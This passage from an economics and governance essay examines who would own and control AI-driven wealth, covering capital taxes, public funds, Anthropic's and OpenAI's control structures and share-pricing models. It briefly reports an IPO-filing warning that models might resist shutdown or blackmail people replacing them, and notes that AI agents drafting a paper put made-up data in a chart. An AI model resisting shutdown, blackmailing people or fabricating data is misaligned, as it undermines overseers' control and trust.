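The same arithmetic applies to the nightwatchmen. If all of them had the same flaw, every colony would be controlled by a faulty AI that nobody could overpower. Using many designs would avoid this, but each extra design adds another chance that one fails and lets its colony go rogue. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software might eventually make near-perfect reliability possible. It would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

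The rules might be very hard to change. Forethought suggests including a way to update them, such as a vote of all the colonies, but that would also make them easier to corrupt. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nobody could prevent mass suffering in any of them.

The nightwatchman would make it far more realistic for an owner to hold a distant galaxy, but it would protect whichever division its rules recognised. If they recognised the auction in *AI 2040*, the descendants of rich investors might keep their galaxies for billions of years. But investors could not use their AI stock to buy galaxies if the rules recognised equal shares that nobody could sell.

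Forethought wants to delay settlement until people have thought carefully about these rules and know what dangers the nightwatchmen have to prevent. Everyone able to launch a probe would have to wait, because nothing could catch a probe travelling close to the speed of light, and a single company that sent one out early without a nightwatchman could start a colony outside the system.

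## Whether governments will tax, share or take over the gains

Governments could change who gains from AI long before anyone reaches another star. Trammell and Patel, who hope for heavy taxes on capital, think redistribution might get easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that people will keep working and starting companies, but that reason disappears once machines do both. People also tend to see inherited fortunes as less fair than high wages.

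### Whether voters would keep their power

Democracy may not last, because it may have depended on employers needing workers. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson link its spread to industry, which gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. Factory owners lost money when their workers went on strike, so they had a reason to give in to demands for the vote. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing, and people might lose their political power along with their economic power.

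Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things. AI might spread this ability widely, for instance by helping more people engineer viruses. A disgruntled worker could then threaten to release one unless the rich paid $100,000 a year. Such blackmail is illegal, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political choice. They hope societies can find a way to give everyone enough power to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to going to the gym, which people had to start doing to stay fit once their work stopped being physical.

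Jan Kulveit rejects this argument in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. Engineered viruses kill people, so they would do little harm to a state that ran on data centres and robots. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no damage. States now need people to do their thinking and serve as soldiers and police, and they have to worry about revolts. Kulveit expects these needs and the worry about revolts to fade at about the same time as the need for workers.

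Kulveit seems right about viruses, since a threat that would mostly kill other citizens is a poor foundation for democracy. But voters would not need a threat if the machines that replaced officials and police obeyed the elected government. Retired people, for example, have a lot of political influence although few employers need them. Their votes count because officials and police accept the results of elections. Control of the machines may therefore matter more than the tax rate, and voters will have the most influence over who controls them while employers and armies still need people.

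### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is the one Piketty proposed, a tax on capital that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. It would limit the fortunes and the power that comes with them, but it would slow growth more than the same tax would today. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on better technology. Once machines build machines, it will depend on how much of their income the machines' owners reinvest.

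If capital earns 30 percent a year and owners reinvest nine-tenths of that, the economy grows by 27 percent a year. Taxing a third of the return and giving the revenue to people who spent it all would cut growth to 18 percent. After 20 years the economy would be 27 times its original size instead of 119 times. People who owned nothing would still be much better off with the tax, because by then they would be receiving 2.7 times the value of the original capital stock each year. They might do better still if the government delayed the tax, but only if it could still collect it later.

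Capital can also move abroad, and it can move faster when returns are higher. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. With $1 million in each country and a 5 percent return, the investor needs more than eight years to build up $2 million in the low-tax country. With a 100 percent return, the investor has $3 million there after one year, and still has $1 million in the high-tax country.

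With full automation, investors would also no longer need to go where skilled workers live. They could put robot factories almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need strong international agreement. Large countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon be too powerful to threaten.

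In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz is less worried about havens on Earth, because the main powers could restrict movements of capital and impose their will on weaker countries if they wanted to. But he doubts that anyone could collect a tax on a galaxy. Both arguments suggest that governments should agree on a tax early, while most capital is still within their reach and no haven has outgrown them.

### Taxing spending, resources and inheritances

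A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would do less harm to growth than a tax on investment returns. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Someone who invests the $100 for a year at 20 percent will have $120, which buys $96 worth. The investor still gets 20 percent more goods by waiting, the same as without the tax. A tax that took half of all investment returns would leave the investor with $110, a gain of only 10 percent.

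Trammell and Patel accept this, but point out that a consumption tax would not stop a few people from ending up with all the capital. The heirs in their scenario reinvest nearly everything, so they would pay little tax for a long time while their share of the world's wealth grew. They could also put off spending until some government lowered the rate. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood's finding that consumption taxes could do most of the redistribution while AI is still replacing workers. These taxes might fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

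Taxes on land and other natural resources would neither slow growth nor drive capital abroad, because landowners can't move their land or produce less of it. But nobody will want to own land if the tax on it is more than it earns. Only about 5 percent of world income comes from natural resources, so even a tax that took all of that 5 percent would do little about inequality, but it could end poverty. If average income were 20 times what it is now, dividing 5 percent of it equally would give everyone as much as the average person earns today. The tax could also raise more later if the share of income going to resources grows, as Trammell and Patel expect.

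Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI models to become almost irrelevant, because AI software eventually earns very little in their model. They are more hopeful about the idea in *AI 2040* of governments selling permits to build computers and robots and sharing out the revenue. Companies would find this harder to evade, because they would have to pay before they built anything.

Inheritance taxes would probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. People care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. However, Mowshowitz expects that the very rich will no longer die, which would leave no inheritances to tax. Trammell and Patel also suggest making people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would keep the biggest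 savers from outgrowing everyone else, but somebody would have to define what counts as spending. Mowshowitz fears that the owners of galaxies would waste enormous amounts of matter and energy just to comply.

### Sharing ownership

Most of these taxes would leave the same people in charge of the capital. Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal claim on the income from capital. These payments would grow automatically with the economy, whereas under a basic income, owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower growth in payments. The government would have to restrict people from selling their claims, or ownership would soon become unequal again, as it did with Russia's privatization vouchers.

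In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output. Companies might agree because such profits seemed unlikely, so the promise would cost them little when they made it. But a threshold that high could exclude very large profits. Even with a profit margin of 11 percent, each of the four AI companies in Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045 would earn only 0.16 percent of world output.

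In October 2026, Anthropic announced a somewhat similar plan to put 5 percent of its shares in a fund for the public good, if shareholders approved (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15 percent. But the additions would be optional, and Anthropic would own the fund. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, and promised every child in America one share of SpaceX, then worth about $146.

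#### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Governments would still regulate these companies but would promise not to seize them or tax them punitively. In one version, a single American company develops AGI, and each foreign country may own up to some limit, such as 20 percent.

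Bostrom thinks AI companies will be tempting to seize, because they could be extremely rich while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to protect the companies. Rival countries could also invest in the leading project, which might make them a little less desperate to beat it.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project. If all Americans owned such a project equally and nobody else owned any, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But this comparison assumes that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Founders, employees and early investors already hold much of the leading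 developers, so the coefficient for AI companies could easily be above 0.96.

An online critic objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise huge gains for founders and early investors who, in the critic's view, had made human extinction more likely. The critic had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and its value has since risen nearly a thousandfold. Bostrom replied that governments should generally not confiscate what people gained under the existing rules, but could still add, say, 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes above $1 trillion. But the plan rules out rates close to 100 percent, so a government that adopted it would be promising shareholders not to use some of the power that Trammell and Patel want it to use.

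#### A public fund

Governments could instead make the companies hand over shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Newsday reports that Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

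Sanders modeled his proposal on two funds built on oil money. Norway's is worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

A public stake held in a fund would hold up quite well in Trammell and Patel's scenario. If the fund earned 30 percent a year and paid out 5 percent of its value, a yearly payment of $1,000 would grow to about $87,000 in 20 years. Private owners who reinvested nine-tenths of the same return would grow slightly faster than the fund, so a public share that started at half would shrink to 31 percent after 50 years. If the fund paid out 3 percent, the public share would stay at half.

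President Trump has also shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI companies. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds. A 5 percent stake would pay each American about $100 a year at first, by Sanders's figures, and would leave the present owners in control.

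Several senators doubt that the government should own any part of these companies. Senator Angus King asks whether a government would pass a regulation that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned (Chalfant 2026, *Debatable*). Private owners have the same conflict of interest, but they don't write the regulations. Government ownership could be a serious problem for AI safety, because voters who lived on AI dividends might oppose any pause in development.

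### Taking over the companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They suggest turning the companies' research departments into national laboratories and running their data centres like public water or electricity companies. They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic will make a lasting profit, because rivals catch up so quickly, and they don't want to compensate investors generously. Shareholders could therefore lose their companies to the government even if AI never produced great wealth.

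A government might also take over a company that became too successful. Trammell and Patel think that if people cared only about equal incomes, the state might as well own all the capital and share out what it produced. AI managers could run competing state-owned companies, so this would not require central planning. Growth might even be faster, since large pools of capital can earn higher returns. But everyone's income would then depend on whoever controlled the state.

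Bostrom doubts that voters would control a national AI project. During the Second World War, only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. People outside the United States, almost 96 percent of the world's population, would have no vote in an American project.

### What governments have done so far

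The American government has recently bought stakes in many companies, though mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion. The largest holding in chips is 9.9 percent of Intel, for which the government paid $8.9 billion. Many of the deals have only been announced. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 41 deals, of which 15 have closed and another four have closed in part.

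Talks about public stakes in AI developers were at an early stage in June, and Anthropic was reportedly not taking part (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI*). Mollenkamp (2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans. Outside the US, MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in Anthropic, and Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

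American states have raised taxes on high incomes, but the biggest attempt to tax wealth failed. In November 2026, 52 percent of California's voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth. The state's voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* reports that in the same election, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million and Colorado's voters approved a rate of 8.4 percent.

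California also shows how easily billionaires can avoid a local tax by moving. According to CBS News, a Stanford study found that billionaires who had already left the state had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30 percent of its billionaire wealth. The study estimated that the tax would raise only about $30 billion, rather than the $100 billion supporters expected. But moving from California to another state is far easier than leaving the United States, which taxes its citizens wherever they live. Governor Gavin Newsom, who opposed Proposition 40, said he would prefer a national tax on billionaires.

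The vote is also some evidence that the wealthy already use politics to protect their wealth. One committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. The $333 million was a small price for the billionaires, about 1 percent of even the lower estimate of what the tax would raise. Money was probably not the only reason for the result, because Newsom and some large unions also opposed the tax. But if a few people owned almost everything, they could spend far more.

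### Whether the inequality itself is a wrong

Mowshowitz would not mind other people owning galaxies, provided that everyone was rich and safe. He would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth, and an end to ageing and death, in a world where somebody else had far more. On this view, governments would need only a very small tax and would not have to make fortunes more equal.

Patel disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone else could have an income of $10 million a year, because early investments would permanently determine who owned the galaxies. Mowshowitz replies that equal wealth for every human mind is a strange ideal in a world that also contains far more capable AI minds.

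Mowshowitz also cites a review in *Nature* which concluded that economic inequality is not associated with poor well-being or mental health. This is weak evidence about the world in Trammell and Patel's scenario, which is far more unequal than any country has ever been. People also want some things that more production can't supply to everyone, such as the best view or the highest status, and Bostrom notes that even galaxies would not satisfy these wishes.

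There is less disagreement about power. Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because the rich can use money to gain political power. A reader of *Dos Capital* added that people who feel they have no stake in a society stop respecting its property rights, so extreme inequality could destroy the security that Mowshowitz's happy future depends on. Anyone content with $10 million a year would still need assurance that the owners of the galaxies could not stop the payments.

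## What a share in an AI developer gives its holder

In law, a share in an AI developer is a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The directors decide whether to pay any of that out as dividends. If they don't, a shareholder can get money only by selling the share.

A shareholder's claim has no upper limit, so people who expect extreme outcomes want shares rather than bonds. Mowshowitz puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 percent. Someone who lends $1,000 at that rate would get $85 a year even if Anthropic ended up with half of the world's income.

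A share doesn't give its holder ownership of the company's property or the right to control its AI. Shareholders can influence the AI only indirectly, by electing directors, and at Anthropic ordinary shareholders have very little power over who is elected.

### Who controls Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic published its plans for a stock-market listing, and its shares began trading on 19 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of share, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

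| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
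| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

Together, the founders hold about 61 percent of the total vote, so they would win even if all the other shareholders voted against them. They decide by majority how to vote their special share, and each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6 percent of the total vote.

The trust is independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can replace a majority of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can't dismiss him themselves. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees' voting power on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

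According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's founders will lose their special vote once most of them have left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks the founders' vote will last well past when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. Shareholders waiting for the founders to leave may therefore get more influence only after the important decisions have been made.

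Even then, a takeover would be slow. According to KSL, once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, and about a third of the seats will be up for election each year. If the trust's share disappeared too, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules.

#### The founders' pledges

Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the offering price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $139 billion in total, or roughly 9 percent of the company if we count all the shares people have a right to receive. In November, Fortune (2026) valued the pledges at $112 billion and described them as "voluntary, revocable".

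The gifts would take nothing from other shareholders, but they would weaken one of the usual reasons to trust a controlling founder. A founder who owns a third of a company loses a lot of money by neglecting its profits. If Anthropic's founders keep their promises, they will control most votes while owning less than 2 percent of the company between them. They may still care about the share price, because a higher price would make their charities richer. They can also keep some influence over the shares they give away. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that already belong to charitable funds.

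### What Anthropic warns its shareholders about

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Many companies defend spending on a mission by arguing that it will eventually pay off, but Anthropic warns that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of its ordinary shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

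On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Because he said this publicly, shareholders who lose money from a delay will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned.

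How much the mission will cost shareholders is uncertain. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, argues that Delaware courts check only whether directors considered the public benefit, not whether they gave it the right weight. That would let a board put safety far ahead of profit or do the opposite. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors.

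Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people who want to replace them. It adds that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. They do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they don't give probabilities, so an investor can learn almost nothing from the list about how likely a catastrophe is.

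Some of the less dramatic warnings may be more useful to an investor. Anthropic warns that it could lose business if an accident at another developer led to a public backlash and sweeping new rules (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also lists special taxes on AI as a risk, so it is telling buyers that governments might take some of the gains. People who expect shareholders to own galaxies have to assume that this won't happen.

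### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit's mission (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*). Under that cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, even if OpenAI came to own most of the world. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money almost as a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

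In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objected to the plan, arguing that the nonprofit had previously been entitled to most of the profits.

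That objection is strongest if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, because the old cap would then have sent nearly all of that value to the nonprofit. If OpenAI does only moderately well, investors might never have reached the cap, so removing it may shift little wealth from the public to shareholders.

The foundation gets part of it back through a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the foundation gets, so other shareholders will give up the most if OpenAI grows to an unprecedented size. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the change, which puts the threshold at very roughly $5 trillion. Investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. If that value only doubles or triples, other shareholders will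 give up nothing under the warrant. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not explained how much extra equity was involved.

#### What the foundation can do

OpenAI's foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also requires the foundation's approval for any sale of the company, any change to its mission, and most new shares that carry a vote for directors. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

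A less noticed term requires OpenAI to give the foundation, free of charge, whatever research, AI models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, a foundation with large ambitions could use a lot of OpenAI's computing power before any profit reached shareholders.

The foundation may not use these powers much. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nearly the same people sat on both boards and largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

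OpenAI's history suggests that investors can get their way without formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, put so much pressure on the board that Altman was back within five days. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

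This should reassure shareholders for now, but perhaps not in the scenarios where their shares would bring them galaxies. OpenAI's board gave in because the company needed its staff to build models and its investors to pay for them. A company whose AI did all the work would not need staff, and one that could build its own factories and power stations would not need investors.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose work Fortune described in June, count only three companies that have ever let people charged with protecting their mission override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

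### Owning AI through Alphabet or SpaceX

Many people already own part of an AI developer through a larger company. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Amazon has a stake of similar size in Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has been publicly traded since June 2026.

A shareholder in an AI developer's parent company gains much less than a direct shareholder in the developer if the developer does extremely well. Suppose the developer makes up 5 percent of the parent's value and then becomes 100 times as valuable, while the rest of the parent's value stays the same. The parent's shares would be worth about six times as much, while shares in the developer itself would be worth 100 times as much. If the developer failed, the parent's shares would lose only 5 percent of their value.

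A developer's other businesses may also be valuable to shareholders. If Growiec and colleagues are right that physical capital will earn most of the income, Alphabet's data centres could earn more than its models. SpaceX could profit from resources in space even if xAI fell behind, and it already rents computing power to Anthropic. But SpaceX's shareholders have no more control than Anthropic's, because Elon Musk still held most of the power after the company listed.

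### How a claim can shrink while the company grows

When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of it, even if the company prospers. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares at its listing, and each founder's portion of the Class A shares fell from about 3.6 to 3.2 percent. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the banks handling the sale could buy up to 147 million more shares.

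Existing holders do not necessarily lose when a company issues new shares. Anthropic expected about $79 billion for its new shares, which would leave earlier owners with a smaller part of a richer company. Holders do lose when a company sells shares for less than they are worth or gives them away, for instance to a public benefit fund. Companies also give shares to staff as a kind of wage, but a fully automated company would have few staff to pay.

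Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares on agreed terms, can have the same effect. A lender of $1 billion who can convert at $20 a share would get 50 million shares, worth more than $4 billion at Anthropic's offering price. Mowshowitz recommends treating Anthropic's notes as already converted when counting its shares.

Estimates of a holder's stake depend heavily on which shares are counted. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including shares that people had a right to receive, such as through employee stock options (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). A holder who used the lower count would overestimate their part of the company by more than a third.

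In the most extreme scenario, though, dilution hardly matters. At the listing, 1,000 shares cost $83,000 and made up about one 18-millionth of the company, using the higher share count. If Anthropic came to own everything within reach and divided it equally among its shares, the owner of those 1,000 shares would receive as much matter as about 1,100 Milky Ways contain. If the number of shares first grew by 3 percent a year for 50 years, the owner would still receive as much as about 250 contain.

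Whether the company ever distributes anything to its shareholders matters far more. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. This is normal for a fast-growing company and can suit patient shareholders well. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway has paid no dividend since 1967, and many of its shareholders became rich by selling some of their shares. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, too, the fortunes that come to dominate belong to owners who reinvest nearly everything.

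A shareholder can't decide when a developer stops reinvesting its profits and starts paying them out. People buy shares that pay nothing because they expect that they, or a later buyer, will eventually receive the profits. If a developer reinvested forever, it could own most of the galaxy while its shareholders never received anything from it, and they could sell only to people who still believed that a payment would come. At Anthropic, the board would decide when to start paying. Trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the board, and a board with a mission to benefit humanity might always find a better use for the money.

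## What the scenarios imply for the price of AI shares

Someone deciding what to pay for a share has to allow for the chance that the company never pays anything out, along with every other way the future might go. Economists do this by adding up the possible futures:

price = sum of (probability × weight × payoff × fraction honoured)

The payoff is what the share entitles its holder to in a given future, and the fraction honoured is how much of that the holder actually gets. The weight, which economists call the stochastic discount factor, is how much the investor values an extra dollar in that future compared with a dollar today. It is high in futures where the investor is poor and low where the investor is rich. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) starts from the standard version of this rule, in which the payoff includes only what the holder receives.

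### When everyone gets rich

Suppose a $100 share has a 1 percent chance of eventually paying $100,000. That chance gives an expected payout of $1,000, ten times today's price. On this calculation alone, it might seem that anyone who takes the extreme scenarios even slightly seriously should buy.

But suppose AI also makes the investor 1,000 times richer in that future. Under logarithmic utility, which the Kelly rule also uses, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice the money. A dollar in that future therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000, and the scenario adds 1% × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1% of today's price, or one dollar. If shareholders could expect to receive only half of what they were owed, it would add 50 cents.

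Many economic models assume that extra money loses its value even faster than under logarithmic utility. In these models, someone who becomes n times richer puts a weight of 1/n^γ on an extra dollar, where γ measures risk aversion and logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1. If γ is 2, the same scenario adds a tenth of a cent.

Not everyone has such preferences. A person who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people might value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. That person's weight would be close to 1, and the share would be worth $1,000 more to them. Whether the market price reflects this depends on how much money such people have. Even at its peak, Aschenbrenner's fund was tiny compared with the trillions of dollars others have invested in AI companies.

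In some futures, dividends have zero weight in the share price. Andrews and Farboodi point out that nobody would collect dividends after human extinction, and that an extra dollar would be worthless in a society where everyone could already have whatever they wanted. The futures people find most striking may therefore add nothing to the price of a share, however likely they are.

### Shares as insurance

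The result is very different if the shares pay off while the investor gets poorer, for instance because AI has taken the investor's job. Suppose the investor's consumption halves. With logarithmic utility the weight is 2, and a 1 percent chance of a thousandfold payoff adds 20 times today's price. If γ is 4, the weight is 16 and the scenario adds 160 times today's price.

However, someone who owns many of these shares won't be poor when they pay off. Take an investor with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, who expects everything except AI shares to lose half its value in that future. If the investor owns no AI shares, the 1 percent chance adds $20 to the value of the first dollar's worth. It adds only about 95 cents to the next dollar's worth once the investor owns $1,000 of them, and 10 cents at $10,000. This is a good reason to own some AI shares, but not to bet everything on them.

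#### Chen's model

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) asks how much this insurance motive could raise the price of AI shares. Chen assumes that ordinary households can buy listed shares, but not founders' stakes, shares in private firms, or shares in firms that don't exist yet. Economists call such markets incomplete, because people cannot trade away some of the risks they face.

Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' rise by 20 percent.

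Chen sets γ at 4, so the household values a dollar after the singularity about three times as much as before (1/0.75⁴). In normal years the economy grows by 2 percent, and the household values next year's well-being at 96 percent of this year's.

The model calculates the price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend. With no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times their dividends.

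| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. Extinction risk narrows this gap because AI shares do best after a singularity, and investors can't benefit from those gains if the singularity kills everyone.

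At higher probabilities, the model no longer gives a finite price for AI shares. If the insurance motive is strong enough, dividends further in the future add more and more to the share price, instead of less and less as they normally do, and the total has no limit. With the parameters in the table and no extinction risk, this happens once the yearly chance of a jump reaches about 2.8 percent. Many AI researchers would put the chance much higher. In a more extreme version, total consumption grows tenfold and the household loses 95 percent of its share, so its consumption halves. AI shares then have no finite price even at a yearly chance of 0.5 percent.

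A real share can't have an infinite price. Long before that point, households would cut their spending to buy shares, which would make a dollar today more valuable to them. The infinite price mainly means that the model doesn't apply to people who are confident a singularity is coming.

The prospect of government transfers can bring AI share prices back down now, even if the transfers take nothing from today's small shareholders. In the violent version, a 30 percent tax on AI owners would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. People who expected such a tax would need less insurance, so they would pay less for AI shares.

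#### How far to trust it

AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, and they revised the paper until it passed most of the tests. The tests twice caught made-up data in the opening chart. In a preface written without AI, Chen reports that Proposition 3 is wrong as written. The proposition is that households might rationally block AI development that would benefit society overall, and it holds only if there is no extinction risk. The results for share prices don't depend on it, and the ratios in the table follow from the model's equations.

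The economics is a bigger worry than the authorship. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, recently traded at about 94 times its dividends, so Chen's price-to-dividend ratios of 10 to 27 are far too low to match actual prices. Only the gap between the ratios for AI shares and other shares is useful. Chen compares this gap with the performance of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that part of that difference reflects higher earnings.

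The size of the household's loss is also an assumption in the model. If people could buy more shares in the companies that were going to replace them, they would lose less, and the premium would shrink. Anthropic's stock-market listing was a step in that direction.

### What the spending on data centres implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from companies' spending rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They are on course to invest about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

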